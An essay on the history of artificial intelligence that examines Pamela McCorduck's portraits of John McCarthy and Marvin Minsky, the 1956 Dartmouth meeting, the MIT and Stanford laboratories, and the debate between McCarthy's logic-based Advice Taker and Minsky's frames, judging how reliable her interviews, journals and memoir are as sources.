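# Pamela McCorduck's portraits of John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and their laboratories

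## Who McCorduck was and how she came to know the two men

Pamela McCorduck (1940–2021) was a novelist and teacher of English who wrote *Machines Who Think* (1979), a history of artificial intelligence based on long interviews with the scientists who started the field. She counted four of them as its founders: John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. She knew all four and wrote about them again in her memoir, *This Could Be Important* (2019). ETC Press, the Carnegie Mellon imprint that published the memoir, describes *Machines Who Think* as the first modern history of the field. Later histories and textbooks adopted much of its storyline, so errors or biases in her material can reach many people who never read her books.

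McCorduck spent her first years in England. In *Pamela McCorduck on Her Life & Times with AI*, a Jim Rutt Show podcast episode about her memoir, she described being born in a hospital during the Blitz, with a tarpaulin hanging where a bomb had blown out the wall. Her family moved to the United States in 1946, and she grew up around San Francisco. She studied English at Berkeley and paid her way by typing for the business school. In 1960 two assistant professors there, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, asked her to help with a book about artificial intelligence. She had seen the term in course outlines but did not know what it meant. One of them explained that it meant a machine doing things that people would call intelligent if a human did them. She collected papers from small science and engineering libraries around the campus, then cut, pasted and typed. The anthology, *Computers and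 Thought*, came out in 1963 and became the field's first textbook. She later admitted that she had barely understood the book while working on it.

In 1965 Feigenbaum, by then at Stanford, hired her as his assistant. She stayed for about two years, then left for New York, where she studied writing at Columbia. She also published two novels in London. In December 1969 she married Joseph Traub, a computer scientist at Bell Labs. They moved to Pittsburgh in 1971, when Traub became head of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, and McCorduck taught English at the University of Pittsburgh. Newell and Simon were now her husband's colleagues, and Simon became a close friend. The couple left for New York in 1979, the year her history appeared.

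### McCarthy and Minsky

John McCarthy (1927–2011) was a mathematician by training. As an undergraduate at Caltech in 1948, he heard lectures comparing the brain with the computer, and McCorduck traced his wish to build thinking machines to them. Caltech had no computer then, and in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007) he recalled attending a few talks on programming for a machine that did not yet exist. When he really learned to program, in 1955, he could see that a program he had written in 1948 would not have worked. In 1956, while teaching at Dartmouth College, he and Minsky organized the summer research project called the Dartmouth meeting, and he gave the new field its name. He then worked at MIT before moving to Stanford, where he founded the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (SAIL). He invented Lisp, a programming language for handling lists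 of symbols, including lists inside other lists. Researchers in the field used it for decades. By McCorduck's account, he was also the first to propose time-sharing in public, in which a computer switches among several users so quickly that none of them notices the others. He wanted it because it would speed up his own research. He received the Turing Award, the highest honor in computing, in 1971.

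Marvin Minsky (1927–2016) grew up in New York City and studied mathematics at Harvard and then at Princeton, where he and McCarthy overlapped but did not know each other well. His doctoral thesis was a mathematical model of some functions of nerve cells. He was at Harvard at the time of the Dartmouth meeting and spent most of his career at MIT, where he and Seymour Papert led the artificial intelligence researchers. Their book *Perceptrons* (1969) analyzed mathematically what simple networks of artificial neurons can and cannot compute. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky argued that a mind consists of many small, unintelligent parts that produce intelligence by acting together. He too won the Turing Award, in 1969. McCorduck admired him as a teacher, but he did not like that word. He told her he was more of a gardener, who let the plants grow, fed them and pulled the weeds.

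### From Stanford acquaintance to historian

McCorduck met McCarthy in the mid-1960s, when his office was still in the same Stanford building as hers. Around 1966 he came in and asked her to sign a pledge, meant for the student newspaper, to shelter deserters from the Vietnam War. She thought the war was probably criminal but worried about the risk to herself. McCarthy waited, and she signed. Shortly before she left for New York, he followed her out of a party at Feigenbaum's and invited her for coffee. She told him that people considered him odd, and after a long silence he answered, "No. I'm just shy."

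McCorduck hardly knew Minsky before she began the book. In July 1973 she still wrote in her journal that she didn't "know enough about Minsky" to judge what his colleagues said of him. Her portrait of him therefore started from interviews, whereas she had already known McCarthy casually for several years.

The idea for the book came that month. McCorduck and Traub were spending the summer at Stanford, and she had just finished a novel. Feigenbaum told her that McCarthy, who had taken up flying, had made an emergency landing in a remote part of Alaska, where rescuers found him only by chance. She thought of writing a novel about these unusual people, then decided that a history would be easier. She planned to interview a few of them and splice the interviews together. She tried the idea on Traub on July 4 and on Feigenbaum five days later. When she doubted that she was intellectually equipped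 for it, Feigenbaum suggested that she skip detailed technical analysis and write about personalities and the genealogy of ideas. He also arranged a lunch with McCarthy at the Stanford Faculty Club.

McCarthy discouraged her at first. He said it was too soon for a history because the major ideas had not yet emerged, and he thought a mathematical subject he had in mind would make a better book. She replied that she was "not a woman in search of a project." Feigenbaum excused himself, and McCarthy and McCorduck kept talking for nearly four hours, with McCarthy telling one story after another. At the end he said that it was her time. She told him that he was the best argument for the book, and he agreed to cooperate. In her journal she noted his "wonderful intelligent optimism": he seemed to believe that people could be persuaded to do what was best for them, and that any problem caused by technology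 had a technological solution.

His objection had some merit. The field was only seventeen years old, and McCorduck proposed to write its history from the recollections of people in mid-career, who had good reason to care how the story came out. But all four founders were alive and willing to talk, and a historian who waited for the major ideas to emerge might have had fewer founders to interview.

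Newell, Simon and their colleague Raj Reddy agreed to take part, if only, she suspected, to keep her busy in Pittsburgh so that she would not draw Traub away. She also needed the researchers at MIT, though by 2019 she no longer remembered who had introduced her to them. She traveled to Cambridge often and found Minsky welcoming and generous with his time. In February 1977 she spent most of a day at his house in Brookline, which she described in her journal as stuffed with dolls, piñatas, telescope mirrors and musical instruments, with a trapeze hanging from the ceiling beams. He played her fugues he had written, which she could have taken for Bach. She wrote that he was wondering whether to change his life altogether and compose. She would have stayed longer if the house had not been so cold. Three days later the Minskys had her and Traub to dinner.

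McCorduck had more trouble getting money than interviews. She needed it for travel and to pay someone to transcribe her tapes. The Office of Naval Research found the project interesting and said it would think about it. The National Science Foundation said much the same, but pointed out that she was a writer and not a trained historian of science. A National Endowment for the Humanities program for work that joined the sciences and the humanities turned her down at once. Then she received a grant from an anonymous donor at MIT. She learned only after the book came out that the donor was Edward Fredkin, an MIT computer scientist whose private foundation sponsored oddball projects.

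Fredkin was also one of the people she interviewed. She did not know that he was paying, so she can hardly have flattered him for it, though she did know that the money came from someone at MIT. SNAC's *McCorduck, Pamela, 1940-* (2016), an entry in an online catalogue of archival collections, credits a grant from the National Endowment for the Humanities with funding the interviews. McCorduck's account is more likely, because it is much more detailed and people tend to remember who refused them. She may also have forgotten a later, smaller grant. The endowment's files would show whether it funded the interviews.

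### The evidence she left

The interviews are the most valuable part of it. SNAC lists thirty-six scientists whom she interviewed in 1974 and 1975, including McCarthy, Minsky and two prominent critics of the field, Hubert Dreyfus and Joseph Weizenbaum. According to Carnegie Mellon's obituary of her, *Pamela McCorduck's Contributions to the Birth of AI Continued Through Her Generosity* (Aupperlee, 2021), she gave the transcripts and her research materials to the university's archives in 1978. A tape can establish how Minsky answered a particular question in the mid-1970s, but it is much weaker evidence of what happened at Dartmouth in 1956, because the founders were looking back almost twenty years at a meeting whose importance they by then took for granted.

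McCorduck wrote her journals, which are also at Carnegie Mellon, soon after the events they describe. She was still cold from the day at Minsky's house when she wrote about it, and her entry is probably the best source for what she saw there and how it struck her. Some entries, however, are only hearsay. In July 1973 she noted that, according to Traub, Newell and Simon were often perturbed because McCarthy and Minsky would not behave in a "responsible" manner. This is decent evidence of the talk in Pittsburgh but poor evidence of how either man behaved. McCorduck also chose which extracts to print in the memoir.

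McCorduck wrote *Machines Who Think* soon after the tapes were made, and she reproduced some of the stories on them word for word. But she selected and arranged them, and she was open about her own presence in the book, which she subtitled *A Personal Inquiry into the History and Prospects of Artificial Intelligence*. In "A Turning Point", a chapter of her memoir, she recalled that an anonymous reviewer of the manuscript had complained about her personal reactions and opinions. "Well, yes," she wrote. "That was the point." She also admitted that she could not judge the scientific importance of the work she was describing, and that she gave the researchers the benefit of the doubt because they were the most intellectually exciting people she had ever met. The afterword to the enlarged 2004 edition is useful for her opinions at that date but adds little about the 1950s.

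The memoir is the hardest to use, because it mixes all of these with recollection. McCorduck went back to her tapes for parts of it, and mentions hearing the laughter on her recordings of Simon. Other parts quote dated journal entries. Her account of the coffee with McCarthy seems to rest on memory alone. Some fifty years later, she gives the exchange about his shyness word for word but can't say what else they discussed, and guesses it might have been pop music. She may well have the important line right, since she was ashamed of her remark and people remember such moments. But unlike for the 1970s interviews, there is no recording to check it against, and a story can change a lot over decades of retelling without the teller noticing.

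Her late interviews do not help much with this. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Pamela McCorduck*, she used nearly the same words as in the memoir to describe how the planned novel became a history, so the interview is not independent evidence. Carnegie Mellon University's *Libraries Podcast Explores 'The Wild West of Computing'* announces a series that also devotes an episode to her stories.

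Some of the dates in the memoir are doubtful. McCorduck wrote that she began her interviews around Cambridge in March 1975, with Minsky among the first. A later historian, who thought her book leaned too far toward Simon's view of events, cites the transcript of an interview with Minsky dated October 12, 1974. The catalogue's range of 1974 to 1975 allows for either date. Perhaps March 1975 was the start of a second round of visits, or perhaps she misremembered. The five-month difference doesn't affect her portrait of Minsky, but it matters for working out what she had already heard, and from whom, before each interview. The same chapter of the memoir dates *The Society of Mind* to 1988, two years late.

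### How the book was received

Reddy told Aupperlee that many people first encountered artificial intelligence through McCorduck's writing. The book helped her less in her own profession, and ETC Press mentions that she lost a university tenure fight over it.

McCarthy seems to have been unimpressed by McCorduck's book. Long after their lunch in 1973, at an anniversary celebration of SAIL, someone asked him why computer scientists did not write their own histories. He said that it wasn't their job, and that the existing histories weren't very good. McCorduck concluded that he "must never have liked the book," but hoped he meant only that it was by then badly out of date. She is the only source for the remark, and in her account he did not single out her book. Her more charitable reading would fit what he had told her at lunch, that the major ideas were still to come.

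## The Dartmouth meeting as the founders remembered it

McCorduck gave the Dartmouth meeting its own chapter in *Machines Who Think*, at the start of the part titled "The Turning Point". In the table of contents, she wrote that everyone was there, and that the meeting served as a "rite of tribal identification" and set the pattern for later research and personal relations. She retold the story more briefly in her memoir. McCarthy and Minsky, with the backing of Claude Shannon of Bell Labs, the founder of information theory, wanted to explore how machines might come to think as well as people do. They invited Newell and Simon only as an afterthought. According to McCorduck, all the participants had ideas about how to build such a machine, but Newell and Simon arrived with the Logic Theorist, "an actual working program."

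### The Logic Theorist

The Logic Theorist looked for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. It worked backward. To prove a statement B, it could look for an axiom or an earlier theorem of the form "A implies B" and then try to prove A instead. Each step opened up several more, so the number of possible paths grew very quickly. The program used rules of thumb, called heuristics, to ignore the unpromising ones. It also stored the theorems it had proved and used them in later proofs. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the book, and its proof of Theorem 2.85 was shorter than Whitehead and Russell's. Simon wrote to Russell about these results, and Russell took the news with good humor. *The Journal of Symbolic Logic* declined to publish an article that listed the program as a co-author.

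Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw had worked out how the program would run by the end of 1955, and Simon recruited his family to act out the steps. In January he told his students that he and Newell had invented a thinking machine over Christmas. (When McCorduck repeated this to him almost twenty years later, he laughed and asked, "Did I say that?") But Shaw still had to code the program for the Johnniac, a computer at the RAND Corporation, a research organization in California that worked largely for the US military. Newell and Simon helped him in long late-night phone calls.

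Cordeschi (2007), in *AI Turns Fifty*, dates the first proof that the Johnniac printed to August 1956, in the last weeks of the Dartmouth meeting. Newell and Simon stayed only a few days. Unless they came near the end, they brought a complete program, which RAND had described in a report that June, and proofs that people had produced by following its instructions by hand. That was still far more than most of the others had, but McCorduck may be a few weeks early in calling it "an actual working program".

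### The quarrel over credit

In September 1956 the Institute of Radio Engineers held a larger meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts. (McCorduck called it a meeting of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which did not exist until 1963.) McCarthy planned to report on the summer at Dartmouth and to describe Newell and Simon's work as part of it. They objected strenuously and said they would report their own work. Simon remembered tough negotiations with Walter Rosenblith, the session's chairman, who walked the two of them around the MIT campus for an hour or more just before the session began. They finally agreed that McCarthy would speak about the summer in general and that Newell would then present the Logic Theorist.

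McCorduck took Newell and Simon's side. She thought that sharing a platform made the four look equivalent when McCarthy and Minsky had only ideas, and she wrote that Newell and Simon "wanted—and deserved—the credit." The details of the negotiation come from Simon, and she gave no version from McCarthy or Rosenblith. The quarrel is still easy to believe, because Newell and Simon published a paper on the program in one of the institute's journals that same month, and few scientists would want somebody else to announce their main result.

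They did not like the new field's name either. Simon told McCorduck that they had considered a long list of terms and settled on "complex information processing". She found this dreary and preferred McCarthy's choice.

In *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), a short note written from memory, McCarthy explained why he chose the name "artificial intelligence." He recalled editing a volume of papers with Shannon, who wanted a modest title and would not allow any phrase that suggested machine intelligence, so they called it *Automata Studies*. Many of the papers that arrived seemed pedestrian to McCarthy, so for the summer project he wanted to "nail the flag to the mast." He vaguely thought he had come across the phrase "artificial intelligence" before, but nobody had found an earlier use. Cordeschi found that John Mauchly, one of the builders of the early computer ENIAC, used it in public in March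 1956, a few months before the meeting. Mauchly probably got it from McCarthy's circle, since the proposal for the summer project had used it in August 1955 and another speaker at Mauchly's symposium was on the proposal's list of possible participants.

### What McCarthy and Minsky remembered

McCarthy warned in his 1987 note that he had not interviewed anyone or looked at any documents, and that "A historian is required for that." He agreed with McCorduck that Newell and Simon were ahead. He credited them with the first continuous work on artificial intelligence by computer, starting in 1954, and could not recall whether he had heard of them when he was planning the meeting. This fits McCorduck's story that they were invited late. The invitation cannot have been very late, however, because the papers of Ray Solomonoff, a mathematician who took part, include a research proposal from Newell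 and Simon alongside the organizers' proposals.

McCarthy disagreed with McCorduck on one important point. He remembered results from two programs, the second of which was written by Arthur Samuel of IBM and learned to play checkers better. "Minsky and I had theories," he added. By Cordeschi's dates, Samuel had a checkers program running in 1952 and a learning version in 1954, well before the Logic Theorist ran on a computer. Solomonoff's notes of the summer include a session with Samuel on August 6. McCorduck covered checkers programs in a later chapter on games, but she left Samuel out when she contrasted Newell and Simon with everyone else at Dartmouth.

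McCarthy's memory of the summer is also hard to reconcile with McCorduck's remark that everyone was there. He had asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $15,000 and received half, but the money came only in December, when most people already had plans for the summer. Some of those he invited never came, and almost all the others came for short periods that did not all overlap. "There was no real joint work," he wrote. When the Computer History Museum interviewer asked him in 2007 whether the participants were ever all there at once, he replied, "Almost certainly not."

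Hertog (2026) gives a similar account in Dartmouth's alumni magazine, drawing on conference notes in the college's archives. About twenty scientists took part over eight weeks. Some brought their families and stayed all summer, while the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch came for a few hours to explain his view of the brain as a kind of computer. She puts the request at $14,000, but agrees that the foundation granted half and that this was more than enough; McCarthy did not think they had spent it all.

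McCarthy, who organized the meeting, changed his explanation of what went wrong somewhat over the years. In 1987 he mostly blamed the late funding. In *The Dartmouth Workshop*, written in 2006, he said the main reason was that the participants had their own research agendas and "weren't much deflected from them." This was closer to what he had told McCorduck in the 1970s. She made his disappointment clear in *Machines Who Think*, quoting him as saying that people at Dartmouth had stubbornly pursued the ideas they came with and that he saw no real exchange.

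McCarthy may have been too gloomy. People mostly came and went that summer, and the meeting did not produce the breakthrough he had hoped for, but by his own account they exchanged several useful ideas. He got the idea of having a program work on lists of symbols from Newell and Simon, but disliked the language they had built for it and later invented Lisp. Minsky suggested a program for plane geometry that would try to prove only statements that were true in a diagram. Nathaniel Rochester, another of the organizers, took this idea back to IBM, where Herbert Gelernter had a working program by 1959. After Alex Bernstein, also of IBM, presented a chess program he was writing, McCarthy thought of shortening its search by having it stop examining replies to a move once it found one that ruined the move, but Bernstein was unconvinced.

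Few people wrote down what the meeting was like at the time. Grace Solomonoff's *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956* draws on her husband's notes and those of his friends. It quotes a July letter from Ray's then-girlfriend, who wanted to know what he and "Marv" had been doing, since Minsky's wife had heard no more than she had. Another participant, Trenchard More, remembered confusion. *McCarthy former math prof dies at home at 84*, a 2011 obituary in the college newspaper, The Dartmouth, quotes him as saying that everyone had been "groping" for ideas.

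In a filmed interview, *The beginning of the artificial intelligence community*, Minsky (2011) said that he first met Newell and Simon at Dartmouth, and that the meeting "created a community that hadn't existed before." He then began to visit RAND, mostly in the summers, to talk to them and others. This is compatible with McCarthy's complaint, since people can meet for a few days, do no work together and still stay in touch for decades.

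Minsky and McCarthy already knew each other from Princeton, where, according to Nilsson's *John McCarthy* (2012), a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, both were interested in mechanizing intelligence. McCarthy's accounts from 1987 and 2006 both place them with Shannon at Bell Labs in the summer of 1952. When Nilsson interviewed McCarthy in 2007, he supposed that the two had met at the Dartmouth meeting, and McCarthy corrected him.

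McCarthy also misremembered some details. In 1987 he believed that Oliver Selfridge of MIT had signed the proposal, but the fourth name on it, after McCarthy, Minsky and Rochester, was Shannon's. These errors do not affect his main points, and the archives support his account of the short stays.

### The charge that she followed Simon

In 2003 an economist who also studies the history of science reviewed *Machines Who Think*, nearly twenty-five years after it came out. He thought no later popular history had done better. But he had read McCorduck's interview transcripts, and he argued that Simon's view of events dominated her book, from its disdain for philosophers to its choice of Dartmouth as the pivotal event. He complained that she had not disclosed how much her friendships at Carnegie Mellon influenced the book.

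His other main charge was that she had left out operations research, the mathematical study of decisions such as how to schedule production or supply an army. He found only two passing mentions of it in the book. Yet Shaw had told her in June 1975 that he saw artificial intelligence "as a way of going beyond the limits of operations research," and not as the threat from science fiction. She did not follow this up. The reviewer also quoted Minsky, who told her that Newell and Simon "pretended" to care how humans work while his own side pretended not to. The reviewer thought this showed that the field had kept its goals vague so that it could promise practical tools to the military and business and also claim to be explaining the mind.

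He thought RAND had a better claim than Dartmouth to be where the field began. RAND had a team working on what it called "robotology" in 1950, and it employed more programmers than almost anywhere else. People there already expected anyone with a theory of intelligence to put it into code, and the Logic Theorist took shape there. He also thought McCorduck had neglected military money. From 1962 to 1975 the field depended heavily on the Defense Department's research agency, whose officials, he argued, backed it because it might help with command and logistics rather than from any particular wish to build artificial people.

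Much of this holds up. McCarthy wrote that he got the idea for a summer project from a RAND study on a defense topic, which he had heard was a success. Skinner's *Building the Second Mind* (2012) devotes a chapter to Newell, Shaw and Simon's work at RAND before its chapter on Dartmouth. Cordeschi explains why operations research mattered to Simon. Its standard methods found the best answer to a fully stated problem, but managers usually face messy problems with partial information. Simon wanted methods that would find a good enough answer, and heuristics did this. He later recalled that in the field's first five years, applications to business decisions had alternated with applications to psychology.

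The reviewer also has a point about the mathematician John von Neumann. In her table of contents, McCorduck says that von Neumann, unlike Alan Turing, believed computers would never be able to think. But when McCarthy told him about an idea for modeling a brain and its surroundings as two simple machines, von Neumann replied, "Write it up. Write it up." One encouraging conversation does not settle what he believed, but it suggests he did not think the subject was hopeless.

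However, the two main charges are hard to reconcile. Simon often stressed the link with operations research, in interviews and in print, so McCorduck would have included it if she had simply followed him. Her literary frame more likely explains the omission. She wanted to show that artificial intelligence continued an old dream of making minds, which she traced from Homer through the golem to Frankenstein. She wrote that the field had not begun as a search for solutions to practical problems, so production schedules had no obvious place in her account.

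The case for RAND as the beginning is weaker. The reviewer had published a book on the influence of operations research the year before, so he may have been inclined to find that influence everywhere. Cordeschi's evidence makes any single starting point look doubtful. In 1952 Anthony Oettinger, at Cambridge in England, described a program that looked for goods in a simulated set of shops and remembered where it had found them. In March 1955 Oettinger, Rochester and McCulloch spoke at an engineers' symposium on machines that simulate the brain, with Minsky among the discussants. They were already debating whether such machines should copy people or merely be useful, and how to give a computer common sense.

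McCorduck's memoir makes clear that she and Simon were friends. He walked home past her house in Pittsburgh and stopped for a sherry almost every week. She wrote that they flirted shamelessly, and that she had "a sweet tooth for Herb." In 1976, while she was working on the book, she and Simon planned a discussion group called the Squirrel Hill Sages, which met regularly for perhaps two years. Its eight members included the Simons, the Newells, McCorduck and her husband. She was therefore seeing two of the four founders, Simon and Newell, socially in one another's homes while she was writing their history.

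McCorduck saw Simon's faults. In the memoir she called some of his predictions farfetched, described his harsh style in debate, and said he had bitter lifelong enemies. She also quoted him as saying that he and Newell had come out of "the behavioral sciences, economics, and operations research," which supplies some of what the reviewer had found missing. But she published all this forty years after the history, and a reader in 1979 could hardly have guessed from the words "personal inquiry" in its subtitle how often Simon came to her home for drinks.

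The friendship probably affected McCorduck's account of Dartmouth, most clearly in the story of the September quarrel and in her neglect of Samuel. But she did not invent Newell and Simon's importance there. McCarthy, who was on the other side of that quarrel, called them "the stars of the show" in 2006 and told Nilsson a year later that they had been the furthest ahead.

Later historians have mostly moved away from the idea that the meeting was a scientific success. *Conjoined Twins*, a Communications of the ACM column on the field's early history, treats "artificial intelligence" as a brand that a few elite institutions used to win support, and notes that Newell claimed at Dartmouth to have solved problems he had not quite solved. *Symbols versus Cybernetics* credits the meeting with separating the field from related efforts, but not with dramatic advances. *Cybernetics, Automata Studies,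 and the Dartmouth Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2011) uses unpublished archives to trace the meeting's complicated relations with two of those efforts. Nilsson quotes two colleagues who thought the main result was the bond between McCarthy, Minsky, Newell and Simon. McCorduck's description of the meeting as a "rite of tribal identification" is close to these accounts, and has held up better than her claim about the only working program.

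McCarthy remembered that in 1958 he and Minsky told Jerome Wiesner, the head of a large electronics laboratory at MIT, that they wanted to start a project. They asked for a room, a secretary, two programmers and a keypunch, and Wiesner asked whether they would like six graduate students as well. Hertog's recent article therefore also needs correcting, since it says that when the Dartmouth meeting failed to deliver, people dismissed artificial intelligence as a pipe dream and research funding dried up.

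## Two laboratories and two ways to build a thinking machine

### How one laboratory became two

McCarthy and Minsky ran the MIT project together, and neither was its director. Minsky told an interviewer that whichever of them was in that day would answer people's questions. They did not always give the same answer, but each could simulate how the other would think. In the project's first memo, which the Computer History Museum's *LISP 1.5 family* dates to September 1958, McCarthy described the language that became Lisp.

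Minsky recalled in *Introduction to the COMTEX Microfiche Edition of the Early MIT Artificial Intelligence Memos* (1983) that he and McCarthy were both obsessed with how a mind does common-sense reasoning. McCarthy wanted to give such reasoning good logical and mathematical foundations. Minsky worked on how a program should control its heuristics, on reasoning by analogy and on how brains might work.

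McCarthy left MIT because of time-sharing, not because of this difference with Minsky. He explained his departure to Aspray (1989) in *An Interview with John McCarthy*. Around 1960 he came to lead a committee on MIT's future computing needs, which wanted to ask manufacturers for a machine suited to time-sharing. IBM persuaded MIT's president to wait by suggesting it might meet the university's needs at little or no cost, and then did nothing. When the administration asked McCarthy for a new study of the demand, he compared this to asking ditchdiggers whether they wanted steam shovels. He went to Stanford in the fall of 1962. Minsky put the move at around 1964, but warned that his memory was "as treacherous as anyone's." Papert arrived at MIT soon after McCarthy left, and he and Minsky ran the laboratory together for about a decade.

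At Stanford, McCarthy "just sort of announced" a laboratory and appointed himself its director. The Digital Equipment Corporation practically gave him a small computer, and J. C. R. Licklider, who funded computing research at ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, gave him a small contract. McCarthy soon wanted a machine with enough memory for large Lisp programs. Such a machine cost about as much as employing one person for thirty years. He also wanted to build robots, and in his first proposal he expected one to assemble an electronics kit within a couple of years. He had assumed he could buy a suitable mechanical arm, and only later realized that nobody had improved mechanical arms much since the Second World War.

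McCarthy got his laboratory building by luck. A telephone company had almost finished a research laboratory in the hills five miles from campus when it changed its plans, and Stanford ended up with it. His group moved there in 1966, while McCorduck was working for Feigenbaum.

### McCarthy on the hillside

McCorduck remembered SAIL as a low building on a golden hillside, from which she could see Mount Tamalpais on a clear day. Signs on the approach road warned of robot cars, and she imagined her Volkswagen facing one of them in a gunfight. The computers stood in the middle of a large open room. Graduate students had named them after characters in *The Lord of the Rings*, and the numbers on the office doors were in Elvish script. A robotic arm stood in the open until somebody put it behind Plexiglas because it kept hitting passersby.

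McCorduck wrote all this down about fifty years later and was not sure of every detail. She listed Gandalf, Frodo, Bilbo and Gollum among the computers' names and added "maybe even Sauron." But the robot cars were real, and in 1974 a sign in the parking lot still read "CAUTION, ROBOT VEHICLE."

She also remembered that McCarthy had no patience for practical details, and that his deputy, Lester Earnest, kept the laboratory running. McCarthy confirmed this, telling Aspray that he ignored funding proposals as much as possible and that Earnest put them together. He said he went to Washington as rarely as he could, preferring to "get the money by mail order."

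McCorduck wrote much more about SAIL's successes than its troubles. She credited it with work that led to spell-checkers, cheap laser printers and speech recognition. McCarthy remembered that around 1970 ARPA began asking what the laboratory would do for it in the next two years, and that ARPA said it was abolishing robotics, though SAIL continued its robotics work anyway. In 1980 he dissolved the laboratory as an organization and laid off Earnest, because he no longer wanted to be responsible for raising other people's money. The building deteriorated until Stanford had to tear it down.

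McCorduck found McCarthy's intensity awe-inspiring and a little uncomfortable. He was so committed to formal logic that it pained him to write about artificial intelligence without theorems, and when they had coffee in the 1960s she worried that he was lowering his standards to be sociable. Around the same time, she was standing in line for a Janis Joplin concert in San Francisco when he wandered past. She offered him a place in front of her. "No," he said, "that wouldn't be right," and walked to the back. Like the story about his shyness, this one depends on her memory, though she had little reason to embellish such a small incident.

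His politics are better documented. He taught himself Russian, began visiting the Soviet Union in 1965 and later campaigned for Soviet dissidents to be allowed to travel. McCorduck reported, as hearsay, that he smuggled in a fax machine and a copier for one of them. She had stronger evidence for a trip to Czechoslovakia in November 1968, shortly after the Soviet invasion, because he wrote to Earnest about it. He described the damage, assessed the scientists he met and reported on the American pop music he heard.

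### Minsky at home

McCorduck wrote the best passages about Minsky on the day she saw him. Her journal entry for February 7, 1977, the source for the crowded house and the fugues, also describes a human arm fixed to the wall with its main bones painted red, white and blue. Two stacked concave mirrors made a small metal frog appear to float, and she could put her finger through the image. Minsky told her he wrote down the music he heard in his head and discovered any mathematical relationships afterward.

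Then Minsky's wife, Gloria Rudisch, a pediatrician, came home with a life-sized dummy for teaching resuscitation in a suitcase. A hand and a foot in a sneaker fell out when she opened it. The dummy needed repairs before her class, so she and Minsky worked on it while McCorduck and the dog watched. Minsky then carried it out to the car under his arm.

Minsky's remark about being a gardener rather than a teacher is harder to date. McCorduck wrote only that he "once" said it to her, so it may come from a tape, her notes or memory. The remark fits what became of his students. He wrote in 1983 that fifteen of his first twenty had become professors.

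McCorduck thought people overlooked Minsky's generosity. When they discussed an early researcher who had one great success and then nothing more, he told her that circumstances can bottle people up and that this isn't necessarily a failure of intelligence. *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"* (Horgan, 2026) gives a less friendly picture. Before Horgan spent a day with Minsky at MIT in 1993, colleagues warned him that Minsky might be defensive or even hostile, and that blunt questions about the field's falling fortunes could end the interview. Both pictures may be accurate, since McCorduck came as an admirer when the field was young and Horgan as a skeptical journalist when it was doing badly.

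### Three methods

In her memoir, McCorduck distinguished three ways of building a thinking machine. McCarthy wanted to use mathematical logic to state what the machine knew and to reason from it. Newell and Simon wanted to simulate human thinking. They recorded people talking aloud while solving problems, and they wrote programs that took the same steps. Minsky wanted machine intelligence "in any way possible," and McCorduck gave her chapter on the MIT group the subtitle "AI by Hook or by Crook."

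The best illustration of McCarthy's method is his Advice Taker program. He proposed it in *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960), presented at a conference in England in December 1958, when he and Minsky still worked together. He planned to design it with Minsky, but made clear that the paper's views were his own. He said that a program has common sense if it deduces for itself a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of what it knows and is told.

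His example was a person at a desk at home who wants to get to the airport. The program starts with simple facts:

- at(I, desk), at(desk, home) and at(car, home)
- at(home, county) and at(airport, county)
- walkable(home) and drivable(county)

It also has some general rules. If x is at y and y is at z, then x is at z. A person can walk between two points in a walkable place, and can drive between two points in a drivable place if he is at his car. Someone who has gone to a place is at that place. The program's goal is want(at(I, airport)).

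The program first deduces that I can walk from the desk to the car, since both are at home and home is walkable. It then deduces that I could drive from the car to the airport, since home and the airport are both in the county. Another rule joins the two steps into a plan to get from the desk to the airport by walking and then driving. Under a last rule, if a plan can start from the present situation and leads to something I want, I should do its first step. So the program deduces the command do(go(desk, car, walking)) and carries it out.

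The program was attractive because one could improve it by telling it things, without rewriting it. But the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel objected at the conference that "walk to your car" could not really follow from the example's premises. A taxi might be cheaper, or one might cancel the flight. The example also ignored time, which matters when catching a plane.

Minsky's alternative was the frame, which he described in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, a 1974 memo that McCorduck called a book. He said he wrote it only by chance. Everyone he told about the idea had found it obvious, until he met someone who disliked it.

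A frame describes a familiar kind of situation, such as a child's birthday party. It has slots for the clothes, present, games, decorations and food. Each slot can have conditions, for example that the host must like the present and that somebody must buy it. Many slots also have a default, such as balloons for the decorations and cake and ice cream for the food. The program uses the defaults until it receives different information.

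Minsky used frames to explain how people understand a short story. A girl is invited to Jack's party and wonders if he would like a kite. She goes to her room and shakes her piggy bank, but it makes no sound. The story never mentions a present, or that presents cost money. A reader who has the party frame puts the kite in the slot for the present, recalls that somebody must buy it, and sees that the girl has a problem. If the next sentence says that Jack's mother served pizza, the pizza replaces the default food and the rest of the frame stays the same. If too much fails to fit, the program looks for a different frame.

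### Minsky's objections to logic

In a criticism attached to his memo, Minsky argued that the logical approach separated facts from knowledge of how to use them. A program with thousands of true sentences could deduce endless others that were true but useless, and the sentences gave it no way to choose which deductions to try. He also thought a developing mind did not need to be consistent, and that people never were.

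His most important objection concerned defaults. In ordinary logic, adding a premise can never remove a conclusion. Suppose we tell the Advice Taker that the car has a flat battery. It still has every premise of its original proof, so it can still prove that I can drive to the airport. We would have to change the rule about driving, and then change it again for an empty tank or a missing key. With a frame, the program just replaces a default.

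McCarthy's answer, published in 1980, was to extend logic. He used the old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a small boat. If somebody suggests walking upstream to a bridge, we object that the puzzle doesn't mention one, though nothing in the puzzle rules one out. McCarthy proposed a rule, called circumscription, that lets a program assume that the only things with some property are those it can show to have it. In a later version, one could write that a car will start unless something is abnormal about it, and the program would assume as few abnormalities as the facts allow. It would conclude that the car will start, then withdraw that conclusion when given the fact about the battery.

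I think this is a good answer to the objection about defaults.

Letting a program withdraw conclusions does less to answer the objection about relevance. The program still has to find the useful facts among thousands, and checking for exceptions can slow its deductions. Patrick Hayes, who had worked with McCarthy, argued in 1979 that most of what frames did could be restated in ordinary logic. If he was right, McCarthy and Minsky disagreed less about what a machine should know than about how to organize that knowledge.

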